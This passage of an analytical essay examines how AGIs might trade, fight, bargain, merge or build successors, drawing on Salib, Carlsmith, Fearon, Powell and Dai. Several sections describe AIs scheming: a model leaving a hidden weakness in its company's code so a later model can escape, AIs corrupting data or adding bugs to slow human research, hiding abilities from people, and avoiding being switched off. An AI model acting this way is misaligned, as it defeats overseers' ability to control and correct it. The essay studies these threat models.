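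Salib and Goldstein (2026) made a legal proposal along these lines in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argued that under present law, people and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict harms both. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could make many small deals, and the long-run gains from trade would far exceed those from war. Salib and Goldstein did not claim that this would prevent every conflict. Repeating the deals is not enough to make trade the better choice, because captured hardware also produces value every day. Trade has to be worth more per day than the expected daily yield of what A could seize.

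Guive Assadi also wants AIs to have property rights, but his argument relies less than Salib and Goldstein's on the weaker side's work. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that they imagine AIs still wanting to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asked why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose wealth apart from federal property is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to allow this and would easily win a civil war. He thought the biggest reason was that total expropriation would destroy trust in property rights and bring economic catastrophe. He cited the collapse that followed the Bolsheviks' seizures of industry and crops between 1918 and 1921.

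A's decision could change if attacking B would frighten away other trading partners. Suppose A trades with several other AGIs, each worth as much to it as B, and the attack frightens two of them away. A then loses 6 designs a day from trade and gains an expected 5.4 from the captured hardware, so attacking never leaves it better off.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains how a rule against theft could last among agents with no compassion. Members of a large group commit to defending whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then has to recruit a majority without being reported, and the recruits have to worry that they will be in the next minority. The rule gives no protection against an agent stronger than all the others combined. It is also weaker when an obvious line divides the group, because everyone can guess whom the others will turn against, and the robbery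 may look like a special case. AGIs might therefore respect each other's property while taking everything people own.

### AIs of similar strength

Yudkowsky's examples involve a party strong enough to take whatever it likes. If two AIs, A and B, are about equally strong, B still can't rely on its comparative advantage to keep it safe, but A has much more to lose from attacking.

Suppose A would lose its own hardware if its attack failed. Working alone, A produces output worth 10 designs a day to it, counting each proof as one design. If the attack has a probability p of success, it brings A an average of 6 × p − 10 × (1 − p) designs a day, before subtracting the resources used to launch it. This exceeds the 2 designs a day from trade only if p is greater than three in four, compared with one in three when A lost nothing further by failing. Two equal AIs would seldom have such good odds,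 except perhaps in a surprise attack. B has a similar incentive to seize A's hardware, so the balance of strength has to deter both of them. The odds of winning and the losses from war also affect the terms they could agree on.

Equals can also negotiate more easily. One participant in the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* argued that the usual barrier to trade is that the parties struggle to coordinate, not that one is more powerful. People can't make a deal with mosquitoes, and killing them is quicker. A superintelligence might likewise find that dealing with people took more effort than it was worth. Two AGIs that think at similar speeds and can describe exactly what they want would have less trouble coordinating.

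On the other hand, AGIs may have less need to trade than people do. A surgeon would need years to learn a lawyer's skills, so it makes sense for each to specialise. An AGI might be able to copy another's proof-writing program in an afternoon. Once A has the program, it can write proofs efficiently itself, and its gain of 2 designs a day from trade disappears. Lasting trade between AGIs therefore depends on things that an AGI can't get by copying itself or another AGI's programs.

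### What a copy could not supply

B could sell A several things of this kind:

- Records that A doesn't have, such as the results of B's drug trials. A new copy of A knows only what A knows.
- Skills that B can't easily hand over, for instance because they depend on unusual hardware or on long training that nobody knows how to repeat.
- A second opinion. If A misses 5% of the errors in its designs, its copy will probably miss the same ones. If B misses 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's, only 0.5% will get past both.
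- Recovery from a disaster. A fault that disables A could disable all its copies too, while B might survive and restart them.
- Work in a place that A can't reach in time, or with customers who trust B and not A.
- Restraint. B can agree to leave A's projects alone, or to help A against a third AGI. A copy of A can't make promises on B's behalf.

A could get some of these by force. If A seized B's disks, it would get the drug records unless B had arranged to erase them, so B has a reason to arrange this and let A know. A could also keep B running as a captive. Proofs from a captive would be fairly safe to use, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A second opinion on a chip design would be worth less, since a captive B might have a reason to leave a flaw where A wouldn't find it.

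Restraint is unusual among the things B can trade because A could also stop B from interfering by destroying it. A has a reason to trade for B's restraint only when destroying B would take more resources or be too risky, so B can trade its restraint only while it remains strong.

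## Why an AI might create another AI

An AI that can't get the help it needs by trading with another AGI could build an AI to provide that help. Suppose an AI called Mapper has the final goal of mapping the whole ocean floor and has 3,000 days of sonar analysis to do. If the work divides evenly, Mapper and 99 copies of itself can finish it in 30 days. AI agents already work in parallel on a larger scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform of the AI company Anthropic, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

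Some work can't be split among copies because its steps must be done in order. If such steps take up 300 of the 3,000 days, 100 AIs need 327 days, and no number of copies can finish in under 300. A successor that works ten times as fast could do everything alone in 300 days, and 100 such successors could do it in about 33.

Mapper might also need an AI in a place that it can't control from a distance. Radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so Mapper couldn't direct a vessel under the Antarctic ice from shore, but a copy of Mapper on board could make the decisions. Or Mapper might lack a skill, such as designing better batteries for its vessels, and training a separate AI to do this may be easier and safer than retraining itself.

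### Exact copies

An exact copy of an AI begins with the same goals as the original. If an AI called Mapper wants the ocean floor to be mapped, so does its copy, and neither cares which of them does the mapping. But if Mapper's goal is "I map as much of the ocean floor as possible", the "I" in the copy's goal means the copy. If there are ten survey ships, each AI then wants all ten, and Mapper has created a rival that is as capable as itself and knows how it thinks.

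The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that goals like this may be common. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, because an AI rewarded whenever anybody in the world made a paperclip would learn very little about making them. Salib infers that an AI's own goals will probably refer to itself too. He may be right, but the training he describes could also produce goals that don't. Mapper is rewarded only for maps it made, but each of those maps also exists, so the rewards fit a goal of making maps itself and a goal of having maps exist equally well.

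A goal that refers to "me" could also make an AI more helpful to its successors. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might feign good behaviour to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) considered an AI that values its own survival regardless of what it ends up wanting. Such an AI would help a future version of itself that prefers staples, even if it now prefers paperclips. People do something similar when they save for an old age in which their tastes will have changed, though few would help a future self who was going to become a murderer. Carlsmith saw no strong reason to expect an AI to have such a specific goal. Whether an AI with a goal that refers to "me" treats its copies as rivals or allies therefore depends on whether it counts them as itself.

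Copies that start with the same impersonal goal can still come to have different goals. After five years of learning under the ice, a copy may not want quite what Mapper wants. Salib also pointed out that large groups, such as governments and corporations, often act in ways their members don't intend.

### Modified copies, successors and specialists

Mapper could retrain a copy on new data, for instance to teach it about coral reefs. Retraining risks goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns to pursue something that accompanied its intended goal during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though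 it needed only half of them.

The maker may have a misgeneralised goal as well. Salib imagined a paperclip-making AI that came to value bending metal into paperclips because bending earned it rewards. It trains a more capable AI with the same reward, and this AI discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The people who chose the reward would consider the new AI an improvement, since it makes more paperclips, but its maker would consider it a failure because it uses up metal without bending any.

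The maker could try to prevent this by connecting both AIs to a single reward calculation, so that neither could score without the other. Salib argued that this would also fail, because the calculation only determines what training reinforces, and the two AIs could still learn different things from it.

A more capable successor is riskier than a modified copy of equal ability. The maker wants it to find strategies that the maker missed, and each new strategy is another opportunity for its goals to change. If they do change, the successor's greater ability also makes it harder to stop. Running the same AI on faster hardware looks much safer, since its goals don't have to be relearned. Salib thought that even this could shift an AI's priorities, because thinking thousands of times faster would give it different opportunities and make the physical world seem painfully slow. This is less worrying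 than retraining, and an AI could test for it by speeding up a little at a time.

An AI that builds a specialist deliberately gives it a different goal. Mapper might build an AI that cares only about batteries because it would be simpler to train or supervise. This can go wrong even if the specialist's goal never drifts. In another of Salib's examples, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. A specialist is safest when its goal is limited, such as designing one battery by Friday, and when it has little power outside its job. Two rival AIs could also build an AI together and give it a compromise goal, but to settle a conflict rather than to gain a skill.

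### Trusting a mind that one cannot predict

Mapper can't check a more capable successor by predicting everything it will do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its makers knew it would try to win, but they couldn't predict its moves, or they would have played as well as it did. They could still trust it because they had written its goal themselves and it could only play chess. Mapper may not have written its successor's goal itself, and the successor may be able to do much more than one task.

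*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this the problem of robust delegation. It compares the maker to a monarch who has to leave the kingdom to an heir. One difficulty is that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. If Mapper can't tell whether it values maps or mapping, it can't check whether its successor values the same thing.

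In 2013, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff studied an especially demanding version of the problem, in which an agent builds another like itself, which builds another in turn. They called this tiling, because the agents repeat like tiles across a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the question is how the original agent can trust that all the later agents will keep goals similar to its own.

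In the simplest case, an agent acts only when it has a proof. Suppose Mapper takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms called T, that the action won't sink a ship. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The difficulty arises in four steps:

1. The successor will do only what T proves to be safe.
2. Mapper can't examine all the successor's future actions in advance. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
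3. Mapper's own proofs also have to come from T. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", it can already prove S.
4. If Mapper could prove its guarantee for every possible action, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including steering a ship into an iceberg.

So if T is reliable, Mapper can't get the guarantee from it. This problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, arises even though the two AIs have the same goal, axioms and standard of caution.

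Mapper could add an axiom stating that T is reliable. It could then approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses Mapper's own, larger set of axioms. The successor would have the same problem and could approve only an AI with weaker axioms than T. If Mapper started with ten extra axioms, each stating that T and the previous extra axioms are reliable, the line could continue for ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before. An AI that builds successors to be more capable than itself is unlikely to want this.

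An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need the guarantee, as Armstrong noted in 2013. It can build a successor that is very likely to be safe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one generation to the next. It uses versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a problem for agents that insist on proof, and doesn't show that AIs in general can't trust their successors.

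Small doubts can still add up over generations. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on the original goal, the goal has only about a 50% chance of surviving 34 generations. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analysed the related problem of self-modification mathematically and concluded that an agent that optimises imperfectly can drift from its original goals at an exponential rate, whereas an agent that only lacks knowledge does not. Commenting on his own paper as petersalib, Salib wrote that an AI whose goals had drifted would want to keep its new ones, whether its maker had built a separate successor or modified its own code.

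### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Many people expect AIs to take these risks. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost anything one could want. Salib accepted that greater capability is useful, but argued that the usual reasons for people to fear AI are also reasons for an AI to fear a better one. He relied on three premises:

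- Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, so a more capable AI need not want what its maker wants.
- Almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, possibly at its maker's expense.
- Alignment, which means giving an AI the intended goals, is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

These premises show only that an AI has something to fear. Salib's prediction that AIs will hold back from improving themselves also requires that they notice the danger before they can remove it. He considered three abilities: recognising the risk, improving oneself, and aligning the improved version. An AI that learns to align its successors before it can improve itself has no reason to wait. But Salib thought the most likely of the six possible orders was recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment.

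Salib reasoned that the harder abilities seem to include the easier ones. An AI that can deliberately improve itself must already know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is most of what it needs to see the danger. Alignment in turn seems harder than improvement, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable AI with the right goals. If alignment were easier, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could influence it, which would give people time to solve alignment first.

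When Salib wrote, the language model GPT-4 could explain the risk but didn't seem very good at AI research. Later models have improved considerably, but when *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a paper they had never seen, the best attempts achieved only 15% of the original technique's gains. This fits Salib's order so far, although an AI that can explain a danger won't necessarily act on the explanation.

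Even an AI that sees the danger may reasonably accept it. Suppose Mapper expects to map 10% of the ocean floor by itself. A successor with the same goal would map all of it, and a successor with a different goal would map none. Mapper does better on average by building the successor if the chance of passing on its goal is above 10%. If it expects to map 80% by itself, the chance has to be above 80%. An AI with poor prospects alone may therefore still build a successor when alignment is very hard. Salib noted that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He saw this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research, but an AI that expects people to switch it off also has little to lose by building a successor that might not share its goal.

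Waiting is often better than building now or never building. Suppose Mapper would have a 70% chance of passing on its goal to a successor built today, and a 95% chance after ten years of research. If it is patient and nothing threatens it, it will wait. But a rival might overtake it during those ten years and leave it with nothing. Waiting is then better only if the chance of that is below about 26%. Competition can therefore force an AI to build a successor that it considers dangerous.

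Salib recognised this problem and suggested that AIs might handle it better than people do. He thought the situation might be a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone. AIs might reassure each other by revealing their code, and exact copies could guess each other's choices by considering what they would do themselves. There might also be only a few AIs able to improve themselves, which would make agreement easier. But the agreement would have to include all of them. If nine AIs decline to improve themselves and a tenth goes ahead because it doesn't care what its successors want, the tenth may soon be the most powerful.

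People are a more immediate obstacle to such a pause, because they can train a new AI without the old one's consent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though people remained central to the work. Salib speculated that AIs might also work together to slow human research, by corrupting data or adding bugs. They would have to agree among themselves and avoid detection, which is much harder than declining to improve.

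The premise that alignment is equally hard for AIs is also open to doubt. An AI can run experiments on thousands of copies of itself, which nobody could do with a person. Its goal might be much simpler than human values, so it would have less to pass on. It could also limit itself to changes that leave its goals alone, such as more efficient code. Salib's main reply was that an AI's learned goals are scattered over billions of numerical parameters that it may understand no better than people do. The page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI might get around this by working out how to build a much more comprehensible AI. This would help only if the first AI could learn its own goals well enough to write them down.

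Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is secure, patient and unsure of its own goals. It gives much less reason for restraint to an AI that faces rivals or expects people to replace it soon.

### Bargains between successive AIs

An AI that can't pass on its goals might still benefit from helping a later AI. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagined a company that trains Models 6, 7 and 8 in turn. Model 6 wants to create a particular data structure. It can't escape the company's control, but Model 8 will be able to. Model 6 helps write the company's code, so it could leave a hidden weakness there for Model 8 to use.

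It has an obvious reason to do this if Model 8 will share its goal. Model 6 might try to ensure this by influencing how the company trains Model 7, but it would have to know how to shape another AI's goals, do it under supervision, and rely on Model 7 to do the same for Model 8. Similar training might also give all three models similar goals without any interference. Carlsmith expected Model 6's values to be closer to Model 8's than to those of any given person, though he added that different training might make AIs diverge more than people do.

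If the goals differ, Model 6 needs a bargain in which it helps Model 8 in return for a share of whatever Model 8 gains. Suppose Model 6 would have to give up one unit of what it wants now to raise Model 8's chance of success by five percentage points. Success would be worth 1,000 units, and Model 8 would hand over a tenth of them. If Model 8 were certain to hand over that share, Model 6 would receive 5 units on average for the one it gave up. Model 6 therefore does better by helping as long as the chance that Model 8 keeps the bargain is above 20%.

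Model 8 decides whether to pay only after it has escaped, when it already has the help and would lose 100 units by paying. If both AIs existed at once, Model 8 could write a promise into its own code and let Model 6 inspect it. Yudkowsky has described a similar deal between an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Carlsmith pointed out that, for today's kind of AI, the staple AI would need to be able to rewrite itself and the paperclip AI would need to be able to understand the result. The AIs would probably also have to hide these abilities from people.

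Model 8 may not exist yet when Model 6 has to decide, in which case Model 6 can't inspect its code. Yudkowsky suggested that the two could cooperate anyway if each reasoned well about the other. The idea resembles Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver offers a traveller stranded in a desert a lift in return for payment in town. The driver can tell whether the traveller will really pay, so a traveller who would refuse once safe in town never gets the lift. Similarly, if Model 6 can predict Model 8 accurately, it will help only if Model 8 would give it units in return. An AI that would do so keeps 900 units when it succeeds, so the extra five percentage points in its chance of success are worth 45 units to it on average.

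This works only if Model 6's prediction depends on what Model 8 would actually do. A vague guess that later AIs tend to be grateful gives Model 8 no reason to give anything in return, because Model 6 would have made the same guess about an AI that keeps everything. Model 8 must also reason in the required way even though it has already received the help. Carlsmith thought the possibility deserved serious attention, but he also thought Yudkowsky assumed too quickly that AIs could manage it. He found it less plausible for AIs somewhat more capable than people, in a world that people still control, than for the vastly superior AIs that Yudkowsky usually has in mind.

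A credible promise might not be enough, because Model 8 could have less to share than Model 6 hopes. Carlsmith considered a model from a second-tier company that expects many AIs with different values to compete for power after an uprising. Without an agreement among them, that model might get very little or nothing. Whether an AI helps a successor also depends on how much it wants. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may help for a tiny chance of an enormous share. An AI that only wants to make at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, has little reason to risk them on a promise from an AI that doesn't exist.

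## Whether AIs with rival goals must fight

An AI can trade its restraint for something only if the other side gains from that restraint. Both sides may gain even if they want the same matter for incompatible purposes, such as steel that one would make into paperclips and the other into staples. They are in much the same position as states that claim the same land, and political scientists have worked out when such states would do better to divide the land than to fight over it.

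### The bargaining range

War destroys things, so the two sides would always have lost less by agreeing to the final outcome beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as the central puzzle about war. He argued that an explanation of war must show why the two sides failed to find a settlement both would have preferred, not just why a rational leader might expect to gain by fighting.

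Suppose AI A wants paperclips, AI B wants staples, and both want the matter in an uninhabited star system. Getting all of it is worth 1 to either AI, half is worth 0.5, and none is worth 0. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also subtracts a from the value A gets and b from the value B gets, whoever wins. Both AIs know all these numbers.

War is worth p − a to A on average, so A prefers any settlement that gives it a share x larger than p − a. War is worth 1 − p − b to B on average, and a settlement leaves B with 1 − x, so B prefers the settlement whenever x is smaller than p + b. Both AIs therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between p − a and p + b, which Fearon called the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so the range exists whenever fighting would use up or destroy something either AI values.

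If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A settlement gives them 1 in total instead of 0.8, so they have an extra 0.2 to divide. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war, even if the AIs don't like each other and have no goal in common.

This changes the earlier example, in which A did better by seizing B's data centre than by trading for proofs. B could make a better offer than trade at the going price by handing over a little less than 90% of its hardware. A would then save most of the resources it would have used in the attack, and B would be certain to keep a little over 10% of its hardware instead of having a 10% chance of keeping all of it.

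A settlement can still be very bad for the weaker side. If A were certain to win but would lose a tenth of the matter by fighting, B could keep at most a tenth. If A would lose only a millionth, B could keep at most a millionth.

The range also depends on how large the losses from fighting are relative to the stakes. Losing 1,000 data centres matters a great deal in a dispute over 5,000 but hardly at all in a dispute over a galaxy, so AIs with enormous ambitions might have a very narrow range. This is less of a problem if the fighting would damage the prize itself. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a model in which war destroys a fixed fraction of whatever the sides are fighting over. If that fraction is a fifth, the range runs from 0.48 to 0.68 however large the prize is.

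Powell also objected that models of this kind seem to prove too much. If both sides know everything relevant, the satisfied side always does better to make whatever concession will prevent a war, however large. He thought this gave a bizarre account of 1939. As British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted, they became less willing to give it to him, and more information brought war closer. Powell looked for the explanation in commitment problems, where one side would later have a reason to break the agreement. Fearon had already identified these as one of the two main ways rational states can end up at war. The other is private information that a state has a reason to misrepresent. AIs could have either problem, but having different goals isn't enough to cause one.

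### How the goals change the range

An AI that maximizes the number of paperclips values the last tonne of steel as much as the first. Other AIs might value additional matter less once they have some, or need a large amount before any of it is useful. If A's chance of winning is still 0.6 and war still lowers each side's utility by 0.1 units, the range of divisions that both AIs prefer to war depends on how each values a share of the matter.

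| Value of a share x | A needs at least | B will concede at most |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Square root of x | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| x squared | 0.71 | 0.45 |

If the value of a share to each AI is its square root, a quarter of the matter is worth half as much as all of it. A would rather take that quarter than go to war, and B would settle for 9%. Because these AIs dislike gambling and war is a gamble, they could agree on a split even if war had no costs. A's share could then be anywhere from 36% to 84%.

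The last row might describe two AIs that each want to build one gigantic computer whose usefulness grows with the square of its size, so half the matter is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A won't accept less than 71% and B won't accept less than 55%, so no fixed division can satisfy both. Each side would have to lose at least 0.24 from the fighting itself before they could agree on a division, and at exactly 0.24 the only acceptable one would be 60% for A and 40% for B.

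Fearon doubted that many state leaders enjoy gambling on war, and he could think of only Hitler as a possible exception. A leader who enjoys such gambles will keep taking them until the state is gone. This reasoning relies on leaders normally wanting to keep their territory and power. Designers could give an AI almost any attitude to risk, including by accident, so Fearon's argument doesn't carry over to AIs. Reckless AIs would tend not to last, since an AI that wins 60% of its wars has only a 13% chance of surviving four of them, but they could do a lot of damage first.

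The two computer builders still don't have to fight. They could draw lots for the whole star system, with A winning 60% of the time. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from a war. Any draw that A wins with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both, which is the same range as before, with chances in place of shares. Powell showed that this works very generally, because a draw can give each side the same odds as a war without the losses from fighting.

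If B loses the draw, it has nothing, so it would still have reason to start a war worth 0.3 to it. Powell compared this to a contract dispute in which both companies prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit. Arbitration doesn't help them if the loser can go to court anyway. A lottery between AIs likewise needs some way to hold the loser to the result.

Wei Dai described an even sharper conflict in 2008, on a mailing list about advanced AI. His *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* gives the example of two AIs, one of which gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, while the other gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. Anything less is worthless to them. Only one can succeed, and both fail if they wreck the universe in a war or take half each. An equal division is therefore one of the worst agreements they could make, and they would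 do much better to draw lots for which of them gets its 60%.

Some disputes also involve something that can't be divided, such as a throne. Fearon thought that states could usually solve this problem by paying each other, linking the dispute to another one or taking turns. He noted that Mafia dons had apparently avoided expensive wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Rulers often can't use such methods because their subjects wouldn't accept them. For example, nobody could have proposed that two princes alternate as king of Spain. Two AIs could presumably take turns using a supercomputer without anyone objecting.

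### When an AI would rather fight

All of this assumes that AIs lose something by fighting. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considered AIs that might not. A purely spiteful AI acts as though its goal were to minimize another AI's utility. An unforgiving AI would rather punish the other side forever than accept anything less than the settlement it wants. Clifton thought such extreme cases were unlikely, but milder versions could also leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war.

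In the earlier example of AIs that value matter in proportion to its quantity, suppose A also gains half a unit of utility for every unit B loses. War is then less bad for A because it harms B, so A demands at least 57% instead of 50%. If A cares as much about B's losses as about its own gains, it demands at least 60%. However spiteful A becomes, its minimum demand never quite reaches the 70% that B is willing to concede, so spite on one side narrows the range of deals both would accept but doesn't eliminate it.

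If both AIs are spiteful, there may be no division that both prefer to war. If each cares as much about the other's losses as about its own gains, the only division both could accept gives A exactly 60%, and it is no better than war for either of them. If they care more about the other's losses than their own gains, they prefer war to every division. Drawing lots won't help either, because it avoids the harm that each AI wants war to do to the other.

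A company could build a spiteful AI without meaning to. Suppose it trains AIs in a tournament and keeps only the higher scorer from each pair. An AI that gives up 2 points to make its opponent lose 5 gains 3 points relative to that opponent, so the tournament rewards it for making both of them worse off. Clifton pointed out that evolution may have produced spite in animals in a similar way. He also worried that AIs trained to infer what people want could pick up people's biases, including ones that lead people into fights they wouldn't endorse on reflection. He suggested, among other things, finding and removing the training environments that reward such behaviour, if this can be done without making the AIs less competitive.

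Spite may matter more for AGIs than rivalry between goals such as making paperclips and making staples. A paperclip maximiser has no objection to staples as such, and would accept a universe full of them if that produced one more paperclip. If it were also spiteful, it would have a reason to object.

### Choosing one point in the range

A and B still have to agree on A's share, somewhere between 50% and 70%, and here their interests are opposed. Much depends on who makes the last offer. If B can make a single offer that A has to accept or refuse, B will offer just over 50%, and A will take it. If A makes the offer, A can get almost 70%.

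The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that doesn't depend on who speaks last. He wanted a rule that leaves no gain unused, treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike, and gives the same answer whatever units each side uses for its utility. He also required that removing options that wouldn't have been chosen shouldn't change the result. The only rule that meets all these conditions picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

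A's gain over war is x − 0.5, and B's is 0.7 − x. Their product is 0.0075 when A gets 55% and reaches its maximum of 0.01 when A gets 60%. The Nash solution therefore gives A 60%, the same as its chance of winning. The two figures match because war harms both AIs equally. If the harm were only 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, the range would run from 0.55 to 0.85, and the Nash solution would give A 70%. A would get more than its 60% chance of winning because war would harm B more.

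These bargains give more to the stronger side. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* accepts that this is unavoidable and that, in effect, "might makes right". An AI can therefore gain from weapons it never uses. If A can raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, its share under the Nash solution rises by the same amount. B has a similar incentive, so the two could spend a large part of the prize on an arms race that leaves the division unchanged.

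Two AIs could also fail to agree even though both want to. Suppose A irrevocably commits to taking at least 65% of what they are dividing before it knows what B will do, and B commits to taking at least 45%. Either demand would have been acceptable on its own, but together they come to 110%, and the AIs fight a war that neither wanted. Clifton thought this was a danger even for AIs that can inspect each other and keep every promise, since they may have to make some commitments without knowing what others have committed to. Being better able to commit might even increase the danger. One remedy is to commit conditionally, for example by demanding 65% unless the other side has made an incompatible demand, in which case both use a second procedure they find fair.

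### Merging two goals into one

Dividing the star system would leave two armed AIs next to each other. Suppose each has to use 0.15 on defences to keep the other from attacking. After a division of 60% to 40%, A is left with 0.45 and B with 0.25. Both would do better in a war, worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, if the winner could then stop maintaining defences. Powell also described this problem among states, which may prefer to fight when deterring an enemy forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. A and B could avoid both the losses of war and the need for defences by merging into one AI.

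Dai suggested in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AIs with different goals could merge. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to keep its managers and employees working for the owners instead of for themselves. Two AIs could build a third whose goal is a weighted average of their own, check it once while building it, and hand over everything they have to it. The new AI would pursue the goal they had agreed on, so nobody would have to keep supervising it. Dai thought that checking an AI while building it should also be much easier than checking what an existing AI is running. He inferred that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left.

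People now often call such an agreement a value handshake. The LessWrong page *value handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander in which a human-made AI that wants paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. Either could be wiped out in a war. Even the winner would have wasted resources on weapons and might be too weak to resist a third party, and a desperate loser might destroy the universe. If both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight. Alexander's AIs instead merge into one that holds the values of both in proportion to their strength.

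Weighting two AIs' goals in proportion to their chances of winning a fight can leave one of them with nothing. Suppose A and B, with their 60% and 40% chances of winning, build a successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples a weight of 0.4. If it turns a share x of the matter into paperclips and the rest into staples, its utility is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest when x is 1. The successor therefore makes only paperclips, and B would have done better to fight. With equal weights, the successor would be indifferent between paperclips and staples if both needed the same amount of metal, but if one needed slightly less, it would make only that one.

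The trap comes from adding two linear goals. If one AI instead values the square root of the number of paperclips and the other the square root of the number of staples, a successor that weights these goals 0.6 and 0.4 would make about 69% paperclips and 31% staples, which both AIs prefer to war. Linear AIs could instead build a successor that counts only complete sets of three paperclips and two staples. If a paperclip and a staple use the same amount of metal, this successor would divide the metal 60% to 40%, because it would have no use for paperclips without staples to go with them. The AIs could also draw lots and build a successor with only the winner's goal, provided the loser could not back out.

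Dai found a version of the trap two months after he proposed merging. In his example of the AIs that each need 60% of the universe, a successor that added their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. It would agree if the successor promised to toss a coin, but an AI that maximises expected utility can never prefer a coin toss to the better of the two outcomes. So two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into one that is irrational by the standards of decision theory. Dai concluded that the standard theory, made for individuals, might be too narrow for AIs that represent groups.

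Differences in belief can cause similar trouble. Dai imagined two AIs that find an alien safe. The contents are worth 3 units to each of them, and trying a combination uses up a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses are different. Acting alone, each would value an attempt at 2.7 units and go ahead. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. It would value an attempt at only 1.35 units and leave the safe alone, which both original AIs would consider a mistake. They might do better to build a successor that gives more weight to whichever original AI's predictions turn out to be right.

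Dai returned to merging in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* to argue against Robin Hanson's hope that robots would protect people under the same law they used among themselves. If AIs can keep the peace by merging, they won't need a shared law that could also protect people. He also thought that merging could put safer AIs at a disadvantage, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't.

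Readers objected that advanced AIs might not have a utility function that anyone could extract and average. The goals of an AI made from a neural network may be scattered through it in a form that is difficult to write down. Dai replied that, without writing their goals down, the AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode them and optimise a new AI for a weighted average of the outputs, although they would probably have to understand those parts to agree on the weights. If some AIs couldn't isolate their goals, he expected the ones that could to outcompete them by merging. Even without utility functions, AIs could negotiate a compromise and build a successor that pursued it.

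The reply about competition may be right in the long run, but it doesn't help the first AGIs if they can't find their own goals. Building a successor may not help either, because, as Salib argued, an AI may be no better than people at giving a new AI the intended goals. Suppose a merged successor would divide the matter 60% to 40% between A and B if it worked as planned, and would otherwise make neither paperclips nor staples. A prefers this to war only if the chance of success is above 83%, and B only if it is above 75%. A plain division doesn't require either AI to create a new mind, so AIs that are bad at alignment might prefer it even though they would have to use resources to guard a border.

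### Rewriting one's own goals to be trusted

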